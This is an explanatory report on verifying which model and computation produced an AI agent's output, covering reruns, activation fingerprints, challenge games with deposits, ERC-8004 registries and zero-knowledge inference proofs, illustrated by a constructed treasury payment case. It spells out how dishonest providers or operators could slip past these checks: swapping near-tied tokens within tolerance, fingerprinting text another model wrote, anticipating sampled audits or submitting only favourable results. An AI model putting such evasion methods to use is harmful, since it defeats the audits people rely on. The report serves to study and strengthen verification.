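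### Why the same model gives different text

A language model generates one token at a time. It computes a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks a token, usually with some randomness. A fixed seed makes the random numbers repeat, but the logits can still differ slightly between runs.

The cause is rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

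Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of processor, the software, and how many other customers' requests are in the same batch. Some models also send each token through only a few of their many specialised subnetworks, and the choice of subnetworks can depend on the rest of the batch.

These small errors rarely change which token the model picks, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal scores. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that runs mostly agree until the first mismatched token and then diverge, because the model continues from different text.

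Repeated runs differ too often for a verifier to rely on comparing the texts. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always took the highest-scoring token. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), four of 20 repeated runs did not match the original token for token.

### Making reruns comparable

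One remedy is to use *deterministic kernels*, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. If the provider and the auditor also use the same software and type of processor, the auditor can demand an identical result.

Adding in a fixed order is slower because it prevents the processor from dividing up the work most efficiently. *LLM-42* instead lets the model generate tokens at full speed, then replays them in a fixed arrangement so that the order of additions is repeatable. If the replay differs from the original, the system goes back and continues from the replayed version.

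An auditor whose hardware differs from the provider's has to accept small differences between their results. The auditor first measures how much honest runs differ from one another, then sets a limit just above that. A dishonest provider can therefore also deviate up to the limit without being detected.

### Checking tokens against a known seed

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses the seed to make this tolerance narrow. (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference".) It relies on a common sampling rule, Gumbel-Max, which adds a random number to each token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce those random numbers. The check has five steps:

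1. The provider generates text with a known seed and keeps the text.
2. The auditor feeds the prompt and the whole text into a trusted copy of the model, which computes the logits for every position at once.
3. For each possible token `i` at a position, the auditor computes the total `z(i) = logit(i) + T × g(i)`, where `T` is the temperature and `g(i)` the random number from the seed.
4. The token's divergence is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider reported. It is zero if the auditor's copy would have picked the same token, and the auditor caps very large values.
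5. The auditor averages the divergences over many tokens and compares the average with the limit from honest runs.

Step 2 prevents an early mismatch from affecting the comparison of later tokens, because the auditor's copy of the model evaluates each token using the provider's own preceding text. It also saves time, since models often process existing text three to five times as fast as they generate new text.

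Suppose the treasury's planner has written "Pool" and must choose a letter. In the auditor's copy, the totals are 5.45 for "A" and 5.40 for "B", but the provider reported "B". Rounding could explain this divergence of 0.05, but a divergence of 2 would be much harder to explain that way.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 2,000 prompts. More than 98% of tokens matched between honest providers and the auditor. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the most difficult of the three. A value of 1.00 means the check separated honest from deviating runs perfectly, and 0.50 means it did no better than guessing. The values cover only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest runs.

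| Deviation | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.61 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate values in 8 bits | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 within 300 tokens, also counts limits that would flag many honest runs. The auditor could not detect the small change in temperature even with 10,000 tokens, although a few thousand were enough when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

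Token-DiFR is therefore better suited to checking a provider's work over a day than to checking one decision. A payment instruction of about 30 tokens is too short for it to detect even a 4-bit model reliably. The planner's full text before the payment might be long enough to detect a 4-bit model, but not the subtler changes.

The results also depend on what the parties accept as an honest computation. One widely used software library produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit storage, and the researchers left it out of their main baseline. An auditor and an operator should settle what counts as honest before the agent starts work, just as they agree on a decision rule.

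A mismatch needs interpretation, as a trial on real services shows. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a seed. Groq's answers were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's matched those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three providers' answers diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older prompt template, which probably accounts for much of the difference. A provider could also cheat by serving the proper model only at temperature zero, where it expects such tests.

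### Fingerprints of intermediate values

A cheaper model often picks the same tokens, so comparing tokens reveals little about the computation that produced them. Other methods therefore compare *activations*, the intermediate numbers a model computes before it produces each token.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a 258-byte fingerprint every 32 tokens. The fingerprint encodes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, the ones rounding affects least. The auditor recomputes the activations in one pass over the text and compares them with the fingerprint. Computers store each activation as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a series of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits of the activations with matching exponents are too far from those in the fingerprint.

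In the tests, honest runs on different processors and software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A different model produced at least 125, and changed prompts produced at least 67, even when the change only added an instruction to praise tacos. TOPLOC also detected 16-bit computation that the provider claimed was 32-bit. It distinguished 8-bit from 16-bit computation only by a narrow margin, and Ong and colleagues expect slight retraining of a model to be hard to detect.

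Activation-DiFR, a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently and needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It needed only four tokens to identify 4-bit weights on the model in the table above.

A fingerprint shows that the right model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. As Ong and colleagues acknowledge, a provider can let a cheaper model write and then run the proper model over the result. This weakness is serious for agents, because an operator could type "send $48,000 to Pool B" by hand, run the proper model over it and obtain a valid fingerprint. Checking the tokens against a seed makes this much harder.

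*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies activation checks to networks in which strangers' computers each run part of a model. Each computer commits to its activations with a Merkle root. Randomly chosen verifiers recompute the activations and commit to their own results. They risk losing a deposit if they misreport. After both have committed, a smart contract chooses which values everyone must reveal, so a verifier cannot approve the work without doing it.

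Wang and colleagues compared a model's activations on an Apple M4 and an Nvidia graphics card. Of 3,584 values, 1,240 matched exactly. When the Nvidia card ran a quantized version, only 29 matched. The difference is clear, but the published test covers only one model and one kind of substitution.

Their claim that verification takes about 1% of the original computation is less convincing. Their measurements give 0.78%, 2.4% or 3.5%, depending on what they count. The formula behind the claim divides the prompt's length by the combined length of prompt and output, which gives 80% for the 512-token prompt and 128-token output in their test. Each additional verifier also repeats the work. A fifth to a third of the original computation seems a safer estimate for each check, based on the speeds that Karvonen and colleagues report.

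| | Token-DiFR | TOPLOC | VeriLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider stores | The text and the seed | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Activations at each handover between computers, with Merkle roots |
| What the verifier pays | One pass over the text | One pass (81 milliseconds in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model) | One pass, shared among computers and repeated by each set of verifiers |
| What it caught in tests | Wrong seed, quantization, a different prompt template | Another model, changed prompts, lower precision | Quantization |
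| Main gap | Small changes in short texts | Text that another model or a person wrote | Little testing; its token check expects the highest-scoring token, which doesn't suit random sampling |

All three require the verifier to have the model's weights and hardware large enough to run it.

### Checking only some of the calls

Because each rerun costs money, auditors may prefer to check a random sample. If an auditor checks each call with probability `p`, and `m` calls are false, the chance of checking at least one false call is `1 − (1 − p)^m`. With `p` at 1%, the chance is 1% for one false call, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300.

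Sampling therefore works against a provider that cheats regularly to save money, but it offers little protection against a single false answer at a decisive moment. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* finds that spot checks of quantized files are likewise least effective when someone has altered only one part, so it recommends rebuilding the whole file where possible.

A 1% sample of the treasury agent's 2,400 daily actions means 24 checks, and the $48,000 transfer has a 1% chance of being among them. It would be better to check the computations behind every large payment and sample the rest. The auditor must also draw the sample after the operator has committed to the results, because an operator who knows the sample beforehand could report honest results for those cases and false ones for the others.

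These figures assume that a check always detects a false call. If it detects only one in a hundred false calls, and a provider cheats on 10% of calls, each check has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheating. The auditor then needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once.

### The treasury agent's two computations

In the constructed case, the auditor gets the published risk model and the market data behind the later score. Running the model again on that data gives exactly 0.27, so the score in the agent's log is correct. Ideally the auditor compares the unrounded results, because a different program could match a two-decimal score by chance.

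The transfer still fails despite the correct score, because the earlier 0.34 counts. A rerun on the 13:55 data would show whether the service calculated that score correctly.

The planner, the large language model that chose Pool B, is harder to check. If its weights are accessible and the operator kept the full input, settings and seed, the auditor can apply Token-DiFR. An average over the whole text could hide a change to a single letter, so the auditor should also check the token where the planner chose "B" over "A".

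A divergence of zero there means the auditor's copy makes the same choice with the same seed. A large divergence suggests that someone altered the text or used another model. A small one is ambiguous, because two computers can give different results when the totals are nearly equal, even if nobody has tampered with either, and an operator could have swapped the letters without exceeding the tolerance. *FlashProve-Next* accepts a similar margin near ties. Even a perfect match doesn't show why the planner chose Pool B, and finding that out requires reruns with changed inputs.

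### When the weights are secret

If the planner is a closed model, only its provider can rerun it. The provider could use Token-DiFR on its own records and report the result. That would help in a dispute with the treasury's operator, but not in a complaint against the provider.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check such a provider without revealing its weights. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and, with each answer, a commitment to the logits. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and reveals the audit only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove how far its logits were from those of the committed model.

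In tests on open models, auditing a single answer detected 8-bit computation in 1.3% to 10.3% of cases and the substitution of a smaller model in 42% to 99%. Guo and colleagues estimate that the check would flag fewer than one honest answer in 100,000. Normal service slowed by at most 1%, but proving an audited answer took 400 to 900 times as long as producing it. The paper's summary describes auditing without trusted hardware, but the prototype ran its proofs inside a protected area of an Intel processor.

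The design assumes that the provider cheats on at least a tenth of its calls and can't tell which ones come from the auditor. It would probably miss a single false answer to the treasury agent. It also needs the provider to cooperate. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same dependence throughout the field. Of the twenty mechanisms Ansari reviewed for governing models in use, fifteen have a commercial basis today, but he considers them ready only if the company running the model cooperates.

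An auditor can still test the service without its cooperation. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeatedly asks a model for an answer such as a random number between 1 and 100, then compares the pattern of answers with a reference. It cites an earlier study in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave answers that did not fit the published weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) also tests for substituted models.

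An auditor testing an open model can use the published weights as the reference. If the model is closed, the auditor has only the service's earlier answers, which can reveal a change but not which version was advertised. These tests also show only what the service was running on the day of the test, but the auditor of the Pool B transfer needs to know what ran at 14:02 on 3 June.

The provider's stored copy of the call contains the text but does not show which weights produced the reply. An auditor who obtained it would still be unable to determine which weights were used, but the verdict on T-4 does not depend on knowing this.

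## Verifying a computation by open challenge

If a provider is mostly honest, most reruns of its work only confirm what it reported. *Optimistic verification* saves this effort by accepting a result unless someone disputes it. The *submitter*, who reports the result, puts down a deposit. During a fixed *challenge window*, anyone who has the program and its inputs can rerun the computation and dispute the result. If nobody disputes it, the result becomes final. A submitter who loses a dispute forfeits the deposit, part of which goes to the challenger.

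A smart contract usually holds the deposits and settles disputes, but running the whole computation on it would be too expensive. It also can't determine from two conflicting results which party is lying, as *Game of Coding* (2026) describes. Challengers have to put down deposits too, because the challenger may be the dishonest party.

### The bisection game

The usual solution is to make the two parties narrow their disagreement to a single step, which the contract can run itself. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, in which a referee settles disagreements between servers that the client doesn't trust. Truebit brought this method to blockchains, and the layer-2 chains Arbitrum and Optimism use it for ordinary transactions. Agatha (2021) applied it to neural networks, and *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) applied it to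 language models.

Suppose a submitter and a challenger run the same program of 1,048,576 (2^20) steps, and the submitter's run first goes wrong at step 600,000. They agree on the starting state, meaning the full contents of the computer's memory, but not on the final one. In each round of opML's game, the challenger publishes a Merkle root of the state at the midpoint of the disputed stretch, and the submitter accepts or rejects it. If the submitter accepts, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first.

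| After round | Last agreed state | First disputed state | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |
| 2 | 524,288 | 786,432 | 262,144 |
| 3 | 524,288 | 655,360 | 131,072 |
| 20 | 599,999 | 600,000 | 1 |

The contract then runs step 600,000 from the agreed state and compares the result with the two claims. It needs only the few pieces of memory that the step uses, each with 27 hashes that connect it to the Merkle root. A party that fails to answer in time loses.

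Lying about the state at a midpoint doesn't help, because the honest party accepts only states that match its own run. The last agreed state is therefore always correct, and the liar ends up defending a false step. Doubling the number of steps in the computation adds only one round to the game.

### Disputes about language models

This game is difficult to use with language models because the contract's simple virtual machine cannot run a graphics processor's instructions, and rounding can give two honest parties different results.

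Conway and colleagues address the first by playing the game in two phases. The parties first search for the disputed part of the model, using their usual hardware, and then translate only that part into the virtual machine's instructions. This also avoids the machine's 4-gigabyte memory limit, which matters because their seven-billion-parameter model needed about 26 gigabytes. To ensure that honest runs give identical results, opML uses either fixed-point numbers, which can slightly reduce the model's accuracy, or slower software arithmetic.

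TAO instead lets honest results differ a little. Its smallest unit is an *operator*, such as one matrix multiplication, and the tested models had 1,000 to 5,000 of them. Yao and colleagues ran each model on four types of graphics processor, recorded how far the results differed at each operator, and tripled those differences to set the limits. In a dispute, the challenger looks for the first part of the model where the submitter's results differ by more than the limits allow.

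Once one operator remains, a mathematical bound on rounding errors can prove its result wrong without relying on anyone's honesty, but for language models this bound is 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured limits. If the result falls within the bound, a committee reruns the operator and votes using the measured limits, so the verdict depends on most of the committee being honest.

The researchers attacked both checks by making small changes inside the model to alter its next word. On Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded under the mathematical bound. None of the 1,250 attempts succeeded under the measured limits, and 1,000 runs without tampering produced no false alarms.

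The overhead was low. Settings that make the software more repeatable slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. A dispute took 11 to 13 rounds when each round split the model in two, and about three when each round split one of the smaller models into twelve or more parts. During a dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one ordinary run. Recording a result used about 226,000 gas, or about 2 cents at Ethereum's late-November 2026 prices. A full dispute used about 2 million gas, or a little over 20 cents at the same prices.

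These figures come from a test network and exclude communication delays. The models ran at 32-bit precision, whereas many commercial services use 16 bits or fewer. The language-model experiments covered the choice of a single token. For longer texts, Yao and colleagues propose using the same halving method to find the first disputed token, which would add about ten rounds for a reply of 1,000 tokens.

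They also suggest a fixed rule for near-ties, such as taking the alphabetically first option. In the constructed treasury case, the rule would stop an operator from swapping "A" and "B" when their totals are almost equal. Two computers could still differ on whether a gap is small enough for the rule to apply.

### How large the deposit has to be

Let G be the submitter's gain from a false result that is not exposed, S the deposit, and p the probability that someone checks the result and exposes it. The expected profit from cheating is (1 − p)G − pS, so cheating loses money on average if pS exceeds (1 − p)G.

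If an operator stood to gain the full $48,000 of the treasury transfer and p were 5%, the deposit would have to exceed $912,000, or 19 times the payment. Locking up that sum for a week at 4% annual interest would cost about $700. With p at 50%, a deposit just above $48,000 would be enough. The deposit can therefore be small if an auditor reliably checks every large payment.

Only checks that catch a false result count towards p. If people check 5% of results but miss half of the false ones they check, p is 2.5% and the required deposit rises to $1.87 million.

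Yao and colleagues arrive at much smaller deposits because they consider a provider that cheats to save on computing. If a smaller model saves a tenth of a cent per answer, a deposit of just over 2 cents is enough at a 5% detection rate. They argue that deliberate tampering costs more than the fee for the task. But their formula leaves out any gain beyond that fee, and for a payment agent this gain may be the main reason to cheat.

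A well-known company also risks its reputation and a lawsuit, so it may behave honestly with a smaller deposit. An anonymous operator faces less of either risk. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of agent markets, notes that new blockchain identities are often cheap to create, so an operator with a bad record can start again under another name.

### When nobody checks

If submitters never cheat, challengers spend money on checking and earn nothing, so sensible ones stop, and submitters can then cheat without being caught. Conway and colleagues call this the *verifier's dilemma* and show that their basic game has no stable outcome in which submitters are always honest and challengers always check.

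Their remedy is an *attention challenge*. Before revealing the result, the submitter publishes a hash of it. Each registered checker hashes the result together with its own blockchain address. If this hash falls below a threshold, the checker must respond or pay a penalty. Only someone who knows the result can tell whether a response is due. In their example, rerunning the computation costs $0.001, and a checker has to respond in 0.1% of cases or lose $1. The expected penalty for not checking is therefore $0.001, the same as the cost of a rerun, so the penalty would need to be slightly higher to make checking worthwhile. Checkers could still avoid the work by privately sharing one result.

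TAO adds random audits, which users pay for through their fees. This seems more dependable, because the auditors earn money even when everyone is honest.

Conway and colleagues emphasise that a single honest checker is enough to defeat a false result. With ten checkers, each dishonest half the time, they calculate a 99.9% chance that at least one is honest. That holds only if the checkers act independently and the honest ones run the computation.

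An expired challenge window is therefore weak evidence for an auditor. *Fortytwo* (2025), a company's paper on a competing method, reports that an optimistic AI service from ORA processed millions of results without a successful attack. A service whose results nobody checked could have the same history. To support a claim about the computation, the auditor needs a record from an independent party that reran it.

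Even willing checkers cannot verify a computation without the inputs and the model. Conway and colleagues assume that these data are available. A contract could treat missing data as a failed check, but *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) warns that publishing a full trace can expose users' prompts and the model's intermediate values. Yao and colleagues suggest giving access only to authorised checkers where the data or the weights are confidential, but then the challenge is no longer open to everyone.

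### Payments that cannot wait

Challenge windows typically last seven days, according to *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*. They have to leave time for the rerun, and a dispute can take longer. If each party has an hour per move, the 20 rounds in the example above could take 40 hours.

Policy T-4 rules out such a wait, because the market data may be no more than ten minutes old when the agent pays. The treasury would have to send the money first and allow challenges afterwards. A window that opened at 14:02 on 3 June would close on 10 June, five days after Pool B failed. If a challenge succeeded during that time, the submitter would lose its deposit, but the transfer would stand. TAO's formulas divide the forfeited money between the challenger and the committee, without specifying a share for anyone who lost money because of the false result.

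The money could instead go into *escrow*, where a contract holds it until the window closes. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread describes paying an agent this way, with the contract releasing the money after a set time unless the client objects. For the treasury, the parties would also have to agree on whether T-4 applies when the money enters escrow or when it reaches the pool.

In the constructed case, a seven-day escrow would still have held the $48,000 when Pool B failed. Whether the treasury got it back would depend on the escrow's terms. A challenge to the 0.27 score would have failed because the score was correct. The rerun would not have revealed the earlier 0.34.

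### ERC-8004 and its validation registry

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard for AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The first draft appeared in August 2025. The standard provides a common place to record checks like these, with an identity registry for agents, a reputation registry for client feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work.

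To request a validation, the agent's owner or operator names a validator and links to the inputs and outputs, normally with a hash of them. The validator then records a number from 0 (failed) to 100 (passed), using either just those two values or any in between, and may link to evidence. The validator can update the number later, for instance to replace a provisional result with a final one after a challenge window closes.

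The standard contains no bisection game, deposit or challenge window. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, leaves incentives and penalties to each validation service. In the first draft, the validator could be a service with a deposit at stake, a committee or a single trusted agent. A score of 100 is therefore meaningful only if the auditor knows who gave it and how.

The request procedure also favours the operator, who chooses both the validator and the work to be checked. An operator could get its agent a perfect average by submitting only the agent's best results, which in the treasury's case would mean submitting the 0.27 but not the 0.34. The linked files can also disappear, even though the blockchain keeps the hashes permanently.

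The validation registry had no entries on a main network to examine as of the last independent measurement. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch in January 2026 to 13 May and found no confirmed deployment of the registry. *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a late-April list from the infrastructure company QuickNode, shows it only on test networks. Neither source rules out a later launch. The standard was still a proposal in October, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payments between agents.

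The other two registries are active, but their contents are poor evidence. Xiong and colleagues counted about 173,000 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% of those on BNB Smart Chain and 15% of those on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service address. Many of the others were placeholders.

The reputation registry held more than 150,000 feedback records. Depending on the blockchain, Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probable *Sybils*, accounts that one party uses to pose as many. Without their feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum and 87% on Base would have had no valid ratings. Posting a false rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

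Even genuine feedback is hard to connect to a particular job. *AgentValve* reports that more than 98% of the records contain neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) found no task identifier in any of the 219 detailed feedback files it examined. Two of the files referred to successful payments, but neither included a commitment to the agent's output, so an auditor could confirm the payment but not which result it was for.

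## Verifying a computation with a cryptographic proof

Reruns and open challenges both depend on an outside party who has the model and its inputs and will repeat the computation. With a cryptographic proof, the operator runs the computation, does a lot of extra arithmetic, and produces a file that anyone can check later with far less effort and without the weights. Such proofs work because a random test can expose a wrong answer with much less computation than repeating the calculation would take.

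### Checking a matrix product

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an operator reports that A times B equals C:

- `A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]`
- `B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]`
- `C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]`

Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19. Instead of recalculating all the entries, the auditor picks random numbers, say `r = (2, 5)`, and does three smaller multiplications:

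1. B times r gives (5×2 + 6×5, 7×2 + 8×5) = (40, 54).
2. A times that result gives (1×40 + 2×54, 3×40 + 4×54) = (148, 336).
3. C times r gives (19×2 + 22×5, 43×2 + 50×5) = (148, 336).

The last two results match, as they must if C is correct. If the operator had reported 51 instead of 50, step 3 would give (148, 341) and the check would fail.

Computer scientists call this Freivalds' check, after Rūsiņš Freivalds. It can miss an error for some choices of the random numbers. With the false 51, the two sides differ by the second number in r, so the auditor misses the error only if that number is 0. In general, if a row contains a wrong entry and the other numbers in r are fixed, at most one value of the number that multiplies that entry makes the errors cancel. If the auditor draws each number from m possible values, the chance of accepting a false product is therefore at most 1/m. With only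 zeros and ones, the chance is at most one half, and 20 independent repetitions reduce it to less than one in a million. With two billion possible values, a single check is enough for most purposes.

Multiplying two n×n matrices in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 5,120, the width of the open 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, the check takes 79 million multiplications instead of 134 billion, about 1,700 times fewer.

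The operator must not know r before reporting C. An operator who knew that r would be (2, 5) could report a false bottom row of (38, 52), which also gives 336. An auditor who arrives months later was not there to choose r, so most systems use the *Fiat-Shamir* method. The operator computes the random numbers by hashing everything reported so far, so changing C also changes r.

An operator could still try many false versions until a hash happens to let one pass, so the chance of this must be tiny. Solberg (2026) calculates it as about 1 in 10^31 per attempt for *Sable*, a proof system for language models from MoonMath.ai.

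### From one product to a whole network

Freivalds' check still requires the auditor to read all three matrices, and in a language model one of them usually contains weights. Proving a whole network's computation without handing over the weights requires a suitable commitment, exact arithmetic, a way to condense long sums, and a way to handle steps that are not sums or products.

**Commitment.** The provider commits to the weights before answering any questions. An ordinary hash would prevent the provider from changing the weights later, but the provider could not prove anything about them without revealing them all. These systems use *polynomial commitments*, which let the provider prove the value of one particular combination of all the weights.

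The proof does its arithmetic in a **finite field**, where whole numbers wrap around to 0 at a large prime p, as hours do on a clock. Sable uses p = 2,130,706,433. This arithmetic has no rounding, but two numbers that differ by p count as equal, which creates a loophole. Solberg closes it by proving limits on the intermediate results. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2^29, so it cannot wrap around.

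The **sum-check** protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, reduces a claim about whole matrices to a claim about single numbers. In the example above, the auditor picks x = 2 for the rows and y = 5 for the columns. The rows get the factors 1 − x = −1 and x = 2, and the columns get 1 − y = −4 and y = 5. Multiplying each entry of C by its row and column factors and adding the results gives 122. Combining the rows of A using the row factors gives (5, 6), and combining the columns of B using the column factors gives (10, 12). If C is correct, 5×10 + 6×12 must also equal 122, and it does.

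To avoid adding up the terms, the auditor asks the operator for a formula g(k) that gives the first term at k = 0 and the second at k = 1. The honest formula multiplies the straight lines through the condensed numbers:

`g(k) = (5 + k)(10 + 2k) = 50 + 20k + 2k²`

The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 50 + 72 = 122, then picks a random k, say 3, and calculates g(3) = 128. The operator only has to use the commitments to prove that A's line gives 8 at k = 3 and B's line gives 16, since 8 × 16 = 128.

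With the false 51, C would condense to 132, and the operator would need a false formula whose two values add up to 132. Two different formulas of this type can agree for at most two values of k, so a k drawn at random from billions of values almost certainly reveals the false formula. For larger matrices, each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 8,192 terms takes 13 rounds.

**Lookup tables.** Some steps, such as the exponential function that turns scores into probabilities, are neither sums nor products. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) handles them with tables of 65,536 input-output pairs, and proves that each pair the model used appears in the table. In Sable, the proof counts how often each entry occurs. This count also wraps around at p, so a false value used exactly p times would count as zero. Processing 16,384 tokens takes 720 billion lookups, far more than p, so Solberg splits them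 into groups of fewer than p lookups.

The proof then works backwards through the network. It reduces a claim about the output to a claim about the last layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, and continues until only claims about the prompt and the committed weights remain.

### What the statement has to include

A valid proof covers only the statement that the parties wrote down, so leaving out a seemingly minor detail can make the proof misleading. Sable's statement includes the rule for when the model stops writing. Without that rule, the first half of a correct answer would also have a valid proof. If a planner wrote "send $48,000 to Pool B once a person has approved", the operator could present "send $48,000 to Pool B" and leave out the approval condition. Solberg notes that FlashProve, a competing system, accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one.

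As with a rerun, the auditor must know the full input, and the provider must not choose the random seed. Sable derives the seed partly from a number the client picks. A provider could still refuse to answer until the client picked a number that gave a seed the provider wanted, so clients should count refusals.

Exact arithmetic also changes the model. Ordinary services run models with rounded, floating-point numbers, whereas the proof applies to a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's tests on Wikipedia text, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B ranked a different next token highest than the original did at 13.7% of positions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%, so it remains useful despite these differences.

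An operator therefore has to decide in advance to run the version it can prove. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports a test of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software, none of which matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. An operator could not have produced an exact proof for any of those replies afterwards, though the mismatches don't suggest that anybody swapped the model.

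### What zero knowledge adds

Each Sable proof reveals a small sample of the model's encoded weights. Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct all the encoded weights. The system therefore suits models whose weights are already public.

A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by mixing random values into the commitments and messages. FlashProve, which the AI company Anthropic released as a research prototype in November 2026, protects the model's weights this way, but each commitment protects them for only a limited number of requests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests and takes about 39 minutes to prepare.

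Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve does not hide the model's architecture, and that the time needed to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. Zero knowledge also does not hide the prompt from the provider, who has to read it to answer, as Wang points out for NanoZK.

### What the proofs cost

Early systems either handled small models or were slow to prove runs of larger ones. zkLLM, from 2024, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues) focused on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The more recent Sable and FlashProve prove complete runs of large models. Two other recent approaches check random samples of the computation: *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) and *FlashProve-Next*,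 an independent researcher's design.

| System | What one proof covers | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Full run of Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | A100 GPU | 803 s | 183 KB (7B model) | 2.4 s (7B model) | Solberg; Anchuri and colleagues |
| zkGPT | Full run of GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | Solberg |
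| NanoZK | One layer of width 128 | One CPU | 94 s | Up to 7 KB | 1.7 s for the attention part | Wang |
| Lightweight proofs | Sampled paths through Llama 2 7B | Commodity hardware | 5.8 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | Anchuri and colleagues |
| FlashProve | Full run of Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | 223 s for a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Solberg; Help Net Security |
| Sable | Full run of Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 18.8 s | Solberg |
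| FlashProve-Next | Sampled parts of a Qwen3-0.6B run | RTX 6000D GPU | 450 s | 8 MiB | – | *FlashProve-Next* |

Proving times are hard to compare because the proofs cover different amounts of text. Once a text exists, a language model can process the whole prompt and reply in one forward pass. A full proof covers that pass, and developers often divide the proving time by the number of tokens. By this measure, zkLLM took 392 milliseconds per token, Sable took 23 and FlashProve took 9.

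Much of the work is the same however short the text is, though, so proving a single token takes longer than 9 milliseconds. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tested DeepProve, another proof system, and found that going from 4 tokens to 32 made proving only about 1.8 times slower. Proving GPT-2 on 16 tokens took 104 seconds, or 6.5 seconds per token. An operator waiting to release a payment needs to know the total time, while the time per token is more useful for estimating a month's bill.

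In FlashProve's main benchmark, each proof checks only one generated token, at the end of a 1,024-token window. Almost all of the 110 tokens per second that Anthropic reports are therefore tokens the model read rather than wrote. Ticong reports that checking every token of a reply made no measurable difference to the speed, but that option gives a weaker guarantee because it accepts some tokens that were not the model's first choice.

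Even so, proving has become much faster. Sable was 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, although Solberg attributes part of this to a faster graphics card. Infobae cites an earlier system, VerInf, that needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model as FlashProve. Proving still takes much more time than answering. Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model, and FlashProve used about 72 to 94 times the graphics-processor time that ordinary software needed to read the same text. At the public rental prices Solberg uses, the proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

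These figures come from the developers, but both teams have published their code, so others can repeat the measurements. By contrast, the start-up Attestable reports at least 53 tokens per second, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found no public materials for rerunning the company's tests as of 12 August, and Infobae reported in November that the company had still not published its code.

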